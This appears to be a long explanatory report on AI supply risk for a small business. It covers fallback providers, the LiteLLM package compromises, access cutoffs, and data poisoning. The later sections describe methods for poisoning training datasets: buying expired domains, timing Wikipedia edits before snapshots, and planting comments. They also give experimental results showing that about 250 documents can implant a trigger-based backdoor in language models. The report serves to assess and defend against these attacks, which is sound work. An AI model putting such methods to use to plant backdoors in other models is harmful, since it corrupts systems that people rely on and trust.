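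Monoculture can benefit some of the people being assessed. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) modelled a market with many employers and applicants. When employers used a common algorithm, more applicants were matched to their first choice, but employers chose less suitable people overall. The effect on each applicant depended on how employers valued them and on the applicant's tolerance for risk.

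The shop can measure the overlap on its own work instead of relying on leaderboards. It could have staff label 1,000 old photographs and run both models on them. If one model is wrong about 50 and the other about 60, independent errors would put about three photographs on both lists (0.05 × 0.06 × 1,000). If 20 are on both, the models fail together nearly seven times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Staff should check those 20, since some may be their own labelling mistakes.

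A high overlap is a reason not to use the second model to check refunds, but the shop can still use that model during an outage, when it mainly wants the backup to behave like the model it replaces.

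## Building a fallback and checking that it works

A fallback is what an application uses or does when it can't reach its main model. The best-known fallback is another provider's model, but the furniture shop has six other options, some of which need no AI.

| Fallback | Failures it covers | Cost | Loss of quality | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and retry | Brief faults | Almost none | None, if the customer waits | None |
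| Stored answers | Any loss of the model, for common questions | A few hours, plus updates | None for those questions; no help with others | Under a second |
| Simpler feature without AI | Any loss of the model | A few days of programming | Customers do more themselves | Under a second |
| Human staff | Loss of the model, and often of a connector | Wages | Often better answers, but slower | Minutes by day; hours at night |
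| Same model through another cloud | Faults in the first seller's own systems | A second contract and minor code changes | Little or none | Seconds if automatic |
| Another provider's model | Loss of the whole first provider | A second set of prompts and tests | Varies, so the shop must measure it | Seconds if ready; days if not |
| Open-weight model on own machines | Loss of any outside provider | Hardware and someone to run it | Often noticeable | Seconds if running; minutes if it must load |

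The best replacement for most of the assistant's work is probably a page where customers enter an order number and see the courier's tracking status. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommended this kind of fallback after a Claude outage on 2 June. For example, an AI search tool can revert to keyword search and tell users that some features are offline.

Stored answers suit questions with the same answer for everyone, such as how to clean a leather sofa. The shop shouldn't store replies that contain order details or an address, because another customer might see them. Software that matches questions by meaning may also wrongly treat "Can I return a mattress?" and "Can I return a mattress I've slept on?" as the same question.

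Staff can answer unusual questions, but only a modest number of them. If each question takes four minutes, the 100 that arrive between 2 and 4 p.m. on a Tuesday would keep more than three people busy. On the first day of the sale, at 30 questions a minute, the shop would need 120 people.

Buying the same model from a second seller would have worked during Claude's outage on 13 November, but it can't help if the developer withdraws the model everywhere. A model on the shop's own machines would keep running even then. But if the main provider is down 1 per cent of the time, the shop would be paying for hardware that sits idle the other 99 per cent, unless the shop has other uses for it.

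### Why instructions for one model can fail on another

The shop's developer has spent months adjusting the assistant's prompt, the instructions that accompany each question, to suit one model. Some lines only correct that model's tendencies. For example, if it often writes overly long answers, the prompt may demand very short ones. With the same instruction, a model that already answers briefly could leave out the delivery date.

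Tool definitions cause more obvious failures. A tool definition describes what a piece of software does and what information to send it. Suppose the order lookup needs the text "004512". One model sends that, but another treats it as a number and sends 4512, so the lookup finds nothing. A gateway can translate the request into each provider's format, but it can't ensure that two models call the same tool or fill in its fields the same way.

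Safety settings don't transfer reliably either. A provider's content filter doesn't carry over to another provider, and models differ in what they refuse. The backup might refuse a harmless question about a child's bed, or it might give in when a customer keeps demanding a refund that the prompt forbids.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. Layouts that suited one model were only slightly more likely to suit another.

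Even a new version from the same provider can break an application. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, on the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the later version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer can strip out such marks in minutes, but only after noticing them. Both studies used models that are now old, so the shop has to measure the loss on its own questions.

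### Blocking the provider on purpose

Before testing the switch itself, the shop should run both models on old questions and have staff grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample needs to be fairly large. If the main model gets 94 per cent right and the backup 90 per cent, the margin of error on that four-point difference is about five points with 200 questions, which is too wide to tell the models apart, and about two and a half points with 1,000.

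The shop can then cut off the main provider and see what happens:

1. On an ordinary weekday, it blocks the provider for a tenth of visitors and then for all of them. A member of staff stands ready to lift the block if the checkout slows down.
2. The block at first discards requests without replying, which imitates the stalled servers that can tie up every worker. A second run returns errors at once, including the misleading error 429.
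3. Each run lasts at least an hour, because stored data can hide a fault for a while, as it did for about 20 minutes at OpenAI in December 2024.
4. The shop lifts the block and checks that traffic returns gradually and that no refund goes out twice.
5. At night, it repeats the test with a recording of the last sale's questions, sent at their original speed and with refunds switched off.

The night test matters because new accounts often have low rate limits. If the backup provider allows 20 requests a minute and the sale brings 30, a third of customers will get an error, even though the model passed every daytime test.

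During each run, the shop should record:

- the share of questions that ended in an error;
- the time from the start of the block to the first usable answer from the backup;
- the quality of a sample of answers, graded as before;
- the speed of the checkout and the warehouse's packing software;
- the time needed to return to normal after the block ended.

A fallback's usefulness depends largely on how quickly it starts. The median public incident lasts about an hour, so a backup that takes 45 minutes to start will cover only about a quarter of it.

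A backup that passes a test once can still fail a year later if a key has expired or a model has changed. Sending it 1 or 2 per cent of ordinary questions every day would reveal most such problems early.

### When the gateway is the weak point

A gateway can switch providers automatically, but every request then depends on the gateway. In the earlier example, two providers that shared a tenth of their downtime were both down for 0.11 per cent of the time, or 9.5 hours a year. Suppose the gateway is down 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the providers. The assistant works only when the gateway and at least one provider do:

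share of time down = 1 − (1 − 0.0011) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0021

This is about 18 hours a year, nearly twice as long as without the gateway, but far less than the 87.6 hours the shop would lose with a single provider. The gateway would have to be down about 0.9 per cent of the time to cancel the fallback's whole benefit. The shop can avoid most of the extra downtime by letting its server call a provider directly when the gateway doesn't respond. That route needs its own key, stored outside the gateway, and its own test.

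#### LiteLLM and Mercor

A gateway also holds a working key for every provider its owner uses, which makes it attractive to thieves. LiteLLM is a free gateway that translates requests for more than 100 models into one format. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, found LiteLLM in 36 per cent of the cloud environments in its data.

In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process. On 24 March, the group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public site for Python software. Their code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

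LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is more credible because that many downloads in 40 minutes would mean almost 3,000 a minute, while LiteLLM's usual rate is no more than about 2,000.

Some companies installed the malicious code without choosing to use LiteLLM, because another program they used automatically downloaded its latest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were not affected, because the image used specific versions of its components.

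One victim was Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, published samples of what appeared to be Mercor's data and claimed to hold up to four terabytes, including source code. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim, and it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data.

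Meta paused its work with Mercor after a data breach at the supplier. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, and a class action covering more than 40,000 people followed, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The developers mainly worried that the stolen files might reveal how they train their models. None of these reports suggests that anyone altered the training data, but the breach at one supplier put several competitors' secrets at risk.

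The lasting damage to Mercor seems limited, though it apparently lost Meta as a customer. By July, it was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, double that of the previous October, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) gives a later estimate of the attack's scale, based on research on the stolen files. But SOCRadar (2026), a security company, found that 95 per cent of those organisations were in the collection before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The attackers had started collecting days earlier, when they compromised Trivy, so LiteLLM may account for only a small part of the total. The link to Mercor rests mainly on Mercor's own statement.

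In October, an attacker got into LiteLLM again. The company had accidentally published a master key in May, then removed the file without revoking the key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that the attacker used the key to gain full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. A new release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed the rule that week to publish updates more often. On 21 October, the attacker released a malicious version on PyPI and as a packaged image, the form that had been safe in March.

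*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Thieves can run such models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

A business that installs a gateway to survive outages could lose its main provider and its backup on the same day, because it must revoke both keys if they are stolen. PyPI recommends a lock file, which fixes the version and hash of every component, and a "cooldown", which refuses any version newer than a set age, such as three days. PyPI and LiteLLM withdrew all three malicious versions within hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the cooldown.

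### Losing access by decision

A model can also disappear because a company or a government withdraws it. The notice ranges from months to nothing.

| Decision | What customers lost | Notice | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement of an old model | One model | Often 60 days or more | A newer model from the same provider |
| Anthropic's cut to Windsurf, June 2025 | Most direct access to Claude 3 models | Less than five days | Claude through other hosts, or another provider |
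| US export order, 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | An older Claude model, or another provider |
| Pentagon designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Claude in work for the Defense Department | Depends on the agency's instructions | Another developer's model |

Model retirement is the easiest disruption to plan for. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and OpenAI gave three months when it removed GPT-4.5 from its API in 2025. A shop that tests its prompt on the next model early enough should lose no service.

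Windsurf, a coding tool, had much less time. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said in June 2025 that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models. Windsurf hurried to buy capacity from other companies that hosted Claude and warned users of shortages. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A business that competes with its provider, or might soon belong to a competitor, has a stronger reason than the furniture shop to keep an alternative ready.

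Anthropic received the 2026 export order without notice, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The US government directed the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argues that the finding didn't justify a recall. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) describes the measure as unprecedented.

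Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everybody, including businesses with only American staff. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its own services the next day and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds later. Switching to another cloud therefore would not have helped. Switching to an older Claude model would have worked, since the order covered only those two models.

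OpenAI is also partly exposed to this risk. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reported that OpenAI first released its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request. That limit did not apply to models customers already used, but it shows that one government can restrict both leading providers in the same month.

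Automatic switching can create a legal problem. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that companies may need controls on any internal tool or agent that sends requests to an export-controlled model. A gateway that sends requests to whichever model is available could violate export controls without any employee choosing to use the restricted model.

A separate dispute affects companies that work for the Pentagon. In March, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, after the company insisted on limits to how the government could use its models. A California court overturned one designation in August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's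 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the decision, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well. If the shop used software that ran on Claude to furnish offices for the Pentagon, it might have to replace the software even if it had never bought anything from Anthropic.

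### When a second provider is worth the cost

Thoughtworks is wary of automatic switching between different models, because it adds complexity and the customer must keep testing every model it might use. The fees for an idle account are usually small, and most of the cost is paying someone to maintain two prompts and grade two sets of answers.

Using a second provider also gives another company customers' names, addresses and complaints. Its storage rules may differ from the first provider's, and they can vary by model. Anthropic, for example, introduced a requirement to keep customer data for 30 days with Fable 5. A shop that had promised its customers immediate deletion couldn't have used that model as a backup.

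As a rough calculation, suppose the shop's main provider is down for 87.6 hours a year and adding a second one, called directly, would cut this to 9.5, saving 78 hours. Upkeep takes four hours a month at $60 an hour, or $2,880 a year. The order-status page already handles half the questions during an outage, so the second provider helps only with the other half. It is therefore worth paying for only if an hour with no answers at all would cost the shop more than about $74 (2,880 ÷ (78 × 0.5)). If the main provider were down only 0.5 per cent of the time, as the Claude API was in the 90 days to early September, the threshold would be nearly $150. A small furniture shop may well lose less per hour than either figure, while a large retailer would easily lose more than both.

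In a long loss like the one in June, a ready fallback saves only the time the shop would otherwise need to switch providers. That loss lasted 18 days, or 432 hours, about five times the yearly downtime in this example. If the shop could move to a new provider within five days without any preparation, having one ready would save five days rather than 18. For such cases, it's enough to keep an open account and a tested prompt, rerun the tests every few months, and switch by hand. Automatic switching is worth its extra cost mainly for businesses that lose a lot of money in the first hour.

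## Judging whether a shared dataset can be poisoned

A second provider can keep the furniture shop's assistant running, but it can't undo what a model has learned from bad data. To judge the risk of poisoning, the shop needs to know who could have changed the data used to train its image model, and when. A URL-index dataset is most exposed after publication, while a snapshot dataset is most exposed just before the publisher captures the pages.

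### Web addresses that change hands

Suppose the list behind the shop's image model includes pictures from a small table maker's website. The business closes and stops paying for its domain, the name in its web address. Anyone can then register the domain and choose what the old picture addresses return. The new owner can't edit the captions or add entries to the list, but every developer who later downloads the dataset will receive the new owner's pictures. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and a later user see different content at the same address.

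To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up every domain in each dataset from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked whether a registrar, a company that sells domains, offered it for sale, and excluded domains that speculators already owned. From this, they calculated what share of the images a buyer with $1,000 could control.

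The paper's text puts that share at 0.02 to 0.79 per cent for ten datasets. Its table covers 13 datasets and gives slightly lower figures, from about 0.01 to 0.61 per cent, possibly because it uses later prices. These are some of the entries:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share for sale for $1,000 | Minimum downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
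| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 images in the first dataset or 75,000 in the second. That share had been enough to change a model in earlier experiments. Carlini's *Practical poisoning of machine learning models* reports that the domains the researchers actually bought gave them control of 0.01 per cent of each dataset.

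Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones aren't safe either. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1 per cent of its images for $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the websites they collected first had disappeared by then.

An expired domain matters only if people still download the dataset's images from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the ten datasets and recorded requests to them for a year. Their server returned an error instead of a picture, so nobody received altered data. Some of the 15 million requests a month came from web crawlers and other internet users. The researchers therefore counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90 per cent of a dataset's images on their domains, and when those images made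 up at least half of that address's requests to the domains. They found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because this method misses anyone who spreads a download over several internet addresses.

Such lists have remained in demand. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, contains 12.8 billion image addresses with captions and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets from Hugging Face, including half a million in October 2024. These figures count downloads of the lists and smaller subsets, so they don't show how many people then fetched the images.

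#### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues also looked for attacks already under way by searching for domains that had changed owner and now returned different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. It belonged to a speculator and returned an advertisement in place of every picture.

LAION-400M was harder to check because so much of it had changed. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images differed at least slightly from the originals. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. This makes a large, crude attack before that date unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a small attack, since 4.2 million domains had at least one changed image.

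After the release of Stable Diffusion, artists protested by openly trying to spoil future training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recounts that they uploaded pictures with the words "NoAI" to the portfolio site ArtStation. They used their own accounts and didn't need to buy a domain.

Two other studies of such datasets measured dead links. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10 per cent of the LAION-5B links tested no longer worked. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) examined 24 datasets with more than 270 million addresses and found that over 20 per cent of the content was gone.

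Dead links are a poor guide to the risk of poisoning. Often a link is dead because the website's owner deleted the picture, which gives an outsider no control over the address. Neither study counted expired domains for sale, so neither updates the $1,000 figures from 2022 and 2023.

### Checking that a picture is still the same

A publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by including a cryptographic hash of every picture in the list. The downloading software computes the hash of each picture it receives and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match the one in the list. This works only if the publisher computed the hash before anyone tampered with the picture and the software performs the check.

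For years, hardly anyone published hashes for a dataset or checked them. Of the ten datasets in the original study, only PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download programs for each of these two and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. A reviewer objected that the attack revealed no new flaw, since it works only where standard protection is missing. The researchers replied that this was true of every large dataset of the past decade. The reviewer's objection is fair as a comment on the science, but the missing protection still puts a company that trained on one of those datasets at risk.

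After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added hashes of the images. The paper's table still lists all six datasets as having none, presumably because it describes them as they were before the warning. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they saw. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

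The check is optional because it removes a lot of harmless data. If the table maker's website compresses its photographs to load faster, they look the same but the files are different, so the hashes no longer match. Resizing or cropping has the same effect. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have lost two-thirds of the dataset, almost certainly without removing much poison.

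A perceptual hash is more tolerant because it describes roughly what a picture looks like, so a resized copy usually still matches. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. They can reveal accidental changes, but Carlini and colleagues don't consider them a meaningful defence, because an attacker can alter a picture so that its hash still matches.

Publishers can also keep checking their own lists. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, advises publishers to download the content again from time to time and to remove or review anything that has changed. LAION-400M has 183 million changed images, too many to review by hand, but a publisher could start with the domains that have changed owner, as Carlini and colleagues did.

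#### Storing the pictures

Publishers can avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 12.4 million images distributed this way. Its maintainers can store copies because they chose only images marked as free of copyright, mostly from museums, libraries and the media archive Wikimedia Commons. The stored copies stay the same even if a source website later closes.

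Storing the images themselves, as Public Domain 12M does, doesn't easily scale. LAION-5B has about 470 times as many images, and most are probably under copyright. A stored collection also makes everyone depend on one maintainer. Any user of Public Domain 12M can flag an image, which hides it until someone reviews it, and the maintainers can replace it with a similar one. Each item has a public record of changes, without which developers would have to trust that every replacement was harmless.

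### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia forbids automated crawling of its live site and offers snapshots instead. It starts a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each takes nearly a day. The articles are copied in a fixed order, so outsiders can estimate when a particular one will be reached. In what Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning, someone makes a malicious edit shortly before that moment, so editors don't have time to reverse it before it is copied.

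The researchers estimated the exposure without editing anything. They used past snapshots to predict the timing of later ones, usually to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, they found that around a third of reversals took more than an hour. From these two results, they estimated that if someone made one well-timed malicious edit to every English article, 6.5 per cent of those edits would end up in the snapshot.

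NSA presents the 6.5 per cent figure as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison. This share is a theoretical maximum for a single round of edits, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. The figure is more useful as a rough estimate of the chance that one edit to one article succeeds. That estimate may be too low, because the researchers made cautious assumptions about timing and allowed only one attempt per article.

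Most other language editions in the study were more exposed than English, with 22 of the 35 having a higher rate. The rates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Smaller editions take less time to capture, which makes the timing easier to predict. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

Wikipedia could reduce the risk in two ways:

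- It could capture articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep an edit in place for up to a day. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism, so random order over 24 hours would protect about 90 per cent of articles (1 − 2.5 ÷ 24).
- It could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors reverse about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so a snapshot would contain about a fifth as much.

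Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. In May 2025, the NSA still described the snapshots as happening twice a month at known times. For their own dataset, Meyer and colleagues waited two weeks between listing the images on Wikimedia Commons and downloading them, so that volunteers could remove unsuitable ones. A developer who uses Wikipedia can do something similar by comparing a snapshot with the later edit history and leaving out text that editors soon reversed.

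A delay won't help if an edit looks reasonable. If someone changes the recommended load for a type of shelf from 20 kilograms to 30, the error could survive for months on a rarely read page.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the public text dataset Dolma 3. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, whose pages have no shared team of editors. The pages also have no trusted originals to compare them with, so a hash can show only that a page hasn't changed since the crawl.

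Many of these pages display text from people who don't own the site. Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text could reach a training dataset through public comments. They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for comment sections. They replaced real comments with short questions and answers that represented the poison, working on their own copies of the pages. They then processed the pages with the same kinds of tools that Dolma 3's makers use.

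| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page counts as English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes an automatic quality score | 47.1% | 1,300 |

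Only 5.5 per cent of pages pass all of the last three steps, so the overall share is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. A comment already on a page has a much higher chance of reaching the dataset, about 4 per cent (0.719 × 0.055).

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. Like the 6.5 per cent for Wikipedia, the 0.13 per cent assumes that an attacker tries everywhere. In a crawl of 3 billion pages, that would mean about 100 million comments. But an attacker might need only 250 documents, which were enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. At 0.13 per cent, that would take attempts on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, which is possible with automated posting.

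Several things would make this harder in practice. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, only 23 per cent accepted comments from people without an account. If an attacker used only those pages, the overall share would fall to about 0.03 per cent. The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, so they couldn't measure how many real websites would block or delete such comments. They also started from pages that Common Crawl had already captured, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages it will visit next.

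The filters offer little protection. They let through 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments, not much below the 7.2 per cent for pages with their original comments. They assess each page as a whole, so a planted comment can enter the dataset along with a good article.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with one of OpenAI's smaller models. Random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of pages and a trigger phrase in 6.7 per cent, but a claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting would therefore stop many backdoors but would often let through a comment that falsely praised one brand over another.

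These results come from one public set of filters. The leading AI companies have their own crawlers and filters, and how much planted text those would let through is unknown.

#### Why advertisements don't work

An attacker probably couldn't poison Common Crawl by paying to place text advertisements on thousands of websites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty. Web pages normally use a short program to fetch an advertisement when a visitor opens the page in a browser, and Common Crawl saves the page without running that program.

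Some other crawlers do run such programs. When the researchers did the same on 10,000 pages, 76 per cent of the slots held the advertisement in a separate frame, which the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. About 6 per cent contained ordinary text, but it consisted of topic suggestions from Google and stray code, and none came from advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles, which could reach a dataset because publishers put them on their pages like any other text.

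#### Closing the comment route

Dataset makers could remove comments before extracting a page's text, or filter them separately from the article. Removing them would also discard useful discussions, such as readers' advice on repairing a chair. Dataset makers could compare several crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

A change to the default settings of WordPress, a program for running websites, could also close much of the route at once. WordPress was present on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, and the version that Graf and colleagues tested let people comment without an account by default.

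The NSA recommends trusting material from a web crawl only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop someone who controls a few domains, but it seems less effective against comments, because one person can post the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites.

### Questions to ask about a dataset

An assessor can put these questions to the publisher of a dataset or to the developer who trained on it:

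- **Does the dataset contain the content or only addresses?** If it contains only addresses, when did the developer download the content? A copy from the week of publication is usually safer than one made five years later.
- **Does each picture have a cryptographic hash?** When did the publisher compute it, and did the developer's software reject pictures that failed the check? A hash of the list alone doesn't protect the pictures.
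- **Could the public edit the pages before the snapshot?** If so, did the publisher randomise the order, wait for corrections or remove text that editors later reversed?
- **Does the text include comments?** If it does, did anyone filter them separately from the rest of the page?
- **How much of the training data came from this source?** Wikipedia supplied more than three-quarters of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, so a flaw there mattered far more than it would in a model trained on Dolma 3.
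- **Who can change the dataset now?** Is there a public record of changes, and does anyone recheck the content?
- **Will the supplier certify that it knows of no compromised data?** NSA advises asking for this in writing, along with evidence that the supplier's filters work.

The furniture shop can't answer most of these questions itself, because it has the finished image model but not the pictures it was trained on. It should start by asking the model's makers when they downloaded the pictures and whether they checked the hashes. If the makers checked every picture against a hash from the time of collection, the shop can rule out later changes at expired domains. If they don't reply, the shop should record the answer as unknown. The NSA advises caution with any model that comes without such assurances.

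## Estimating what poisoned data does to a model

The furniture shop may never learn whether someone changed the pictures used to train its image model, but it can estimate the effect of such a change from experiments on deliberately poisoned models. The effect depends on the amount of poisoned data, what the model learns from it, and the training that follows.

### Why researchers counted in percentages

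Older studies usually measured poisoned data as a share of all training data. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are safer, because the attacker must plant more text as the dataset grows. At 0.1 per cent, poisoning a model trained on 11 trillion tokens would take 11 billion tokens of planted text.

Research on image-text models such as CLIP gave an early sign that an attacker could succeed by poisoning a tiny share of the training data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes an attack meant to make a model put one chosen picture in the wrong category. The attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time with three poisoned examples among 3 million. An earlier attack on a different kind of training needed 0.1 per cent of the data, a thousand times that share.

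A backdoor is harder to plant, because it has to work on any picture that contains the trigger. The same study's backdoor attack poisoned 0.01 per cent of the data, which would be 300 examples in 3 million. Someone could have cheaply gained control of that share of LAION-400M by buying expired domains.

The buyer of a domain can't edit the captions, but may not need to. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes attacks that leave the captions unchanged and add the trigger only to pictures whose captions already name the attacker's chosen category. Attackers can also poison the captions themselves. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports a text-based attack that succeeded 95.8 per cent of the time on a dataset of 3 million pairs, compared with 62.5 per cent for an earlier method. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only about one percentage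 point.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) reported the first large test on language models in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first by fine-tuning on good answers and then by preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

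| What the poison taught | Trigger | Effect after the clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Reveal the text of its prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Prefer one product, or believe a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the planted answer |

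The gibberish attack still worked when poisoned documents made up only 0.001 per cent of the training data. But all the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment couldn't show whether the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues could tell the two apart because they gave larger models more data, as developers normally do. Each main model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and its data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random gibberish. These documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000.

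| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers measured the attack's success by running 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and gibberish scores very high. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

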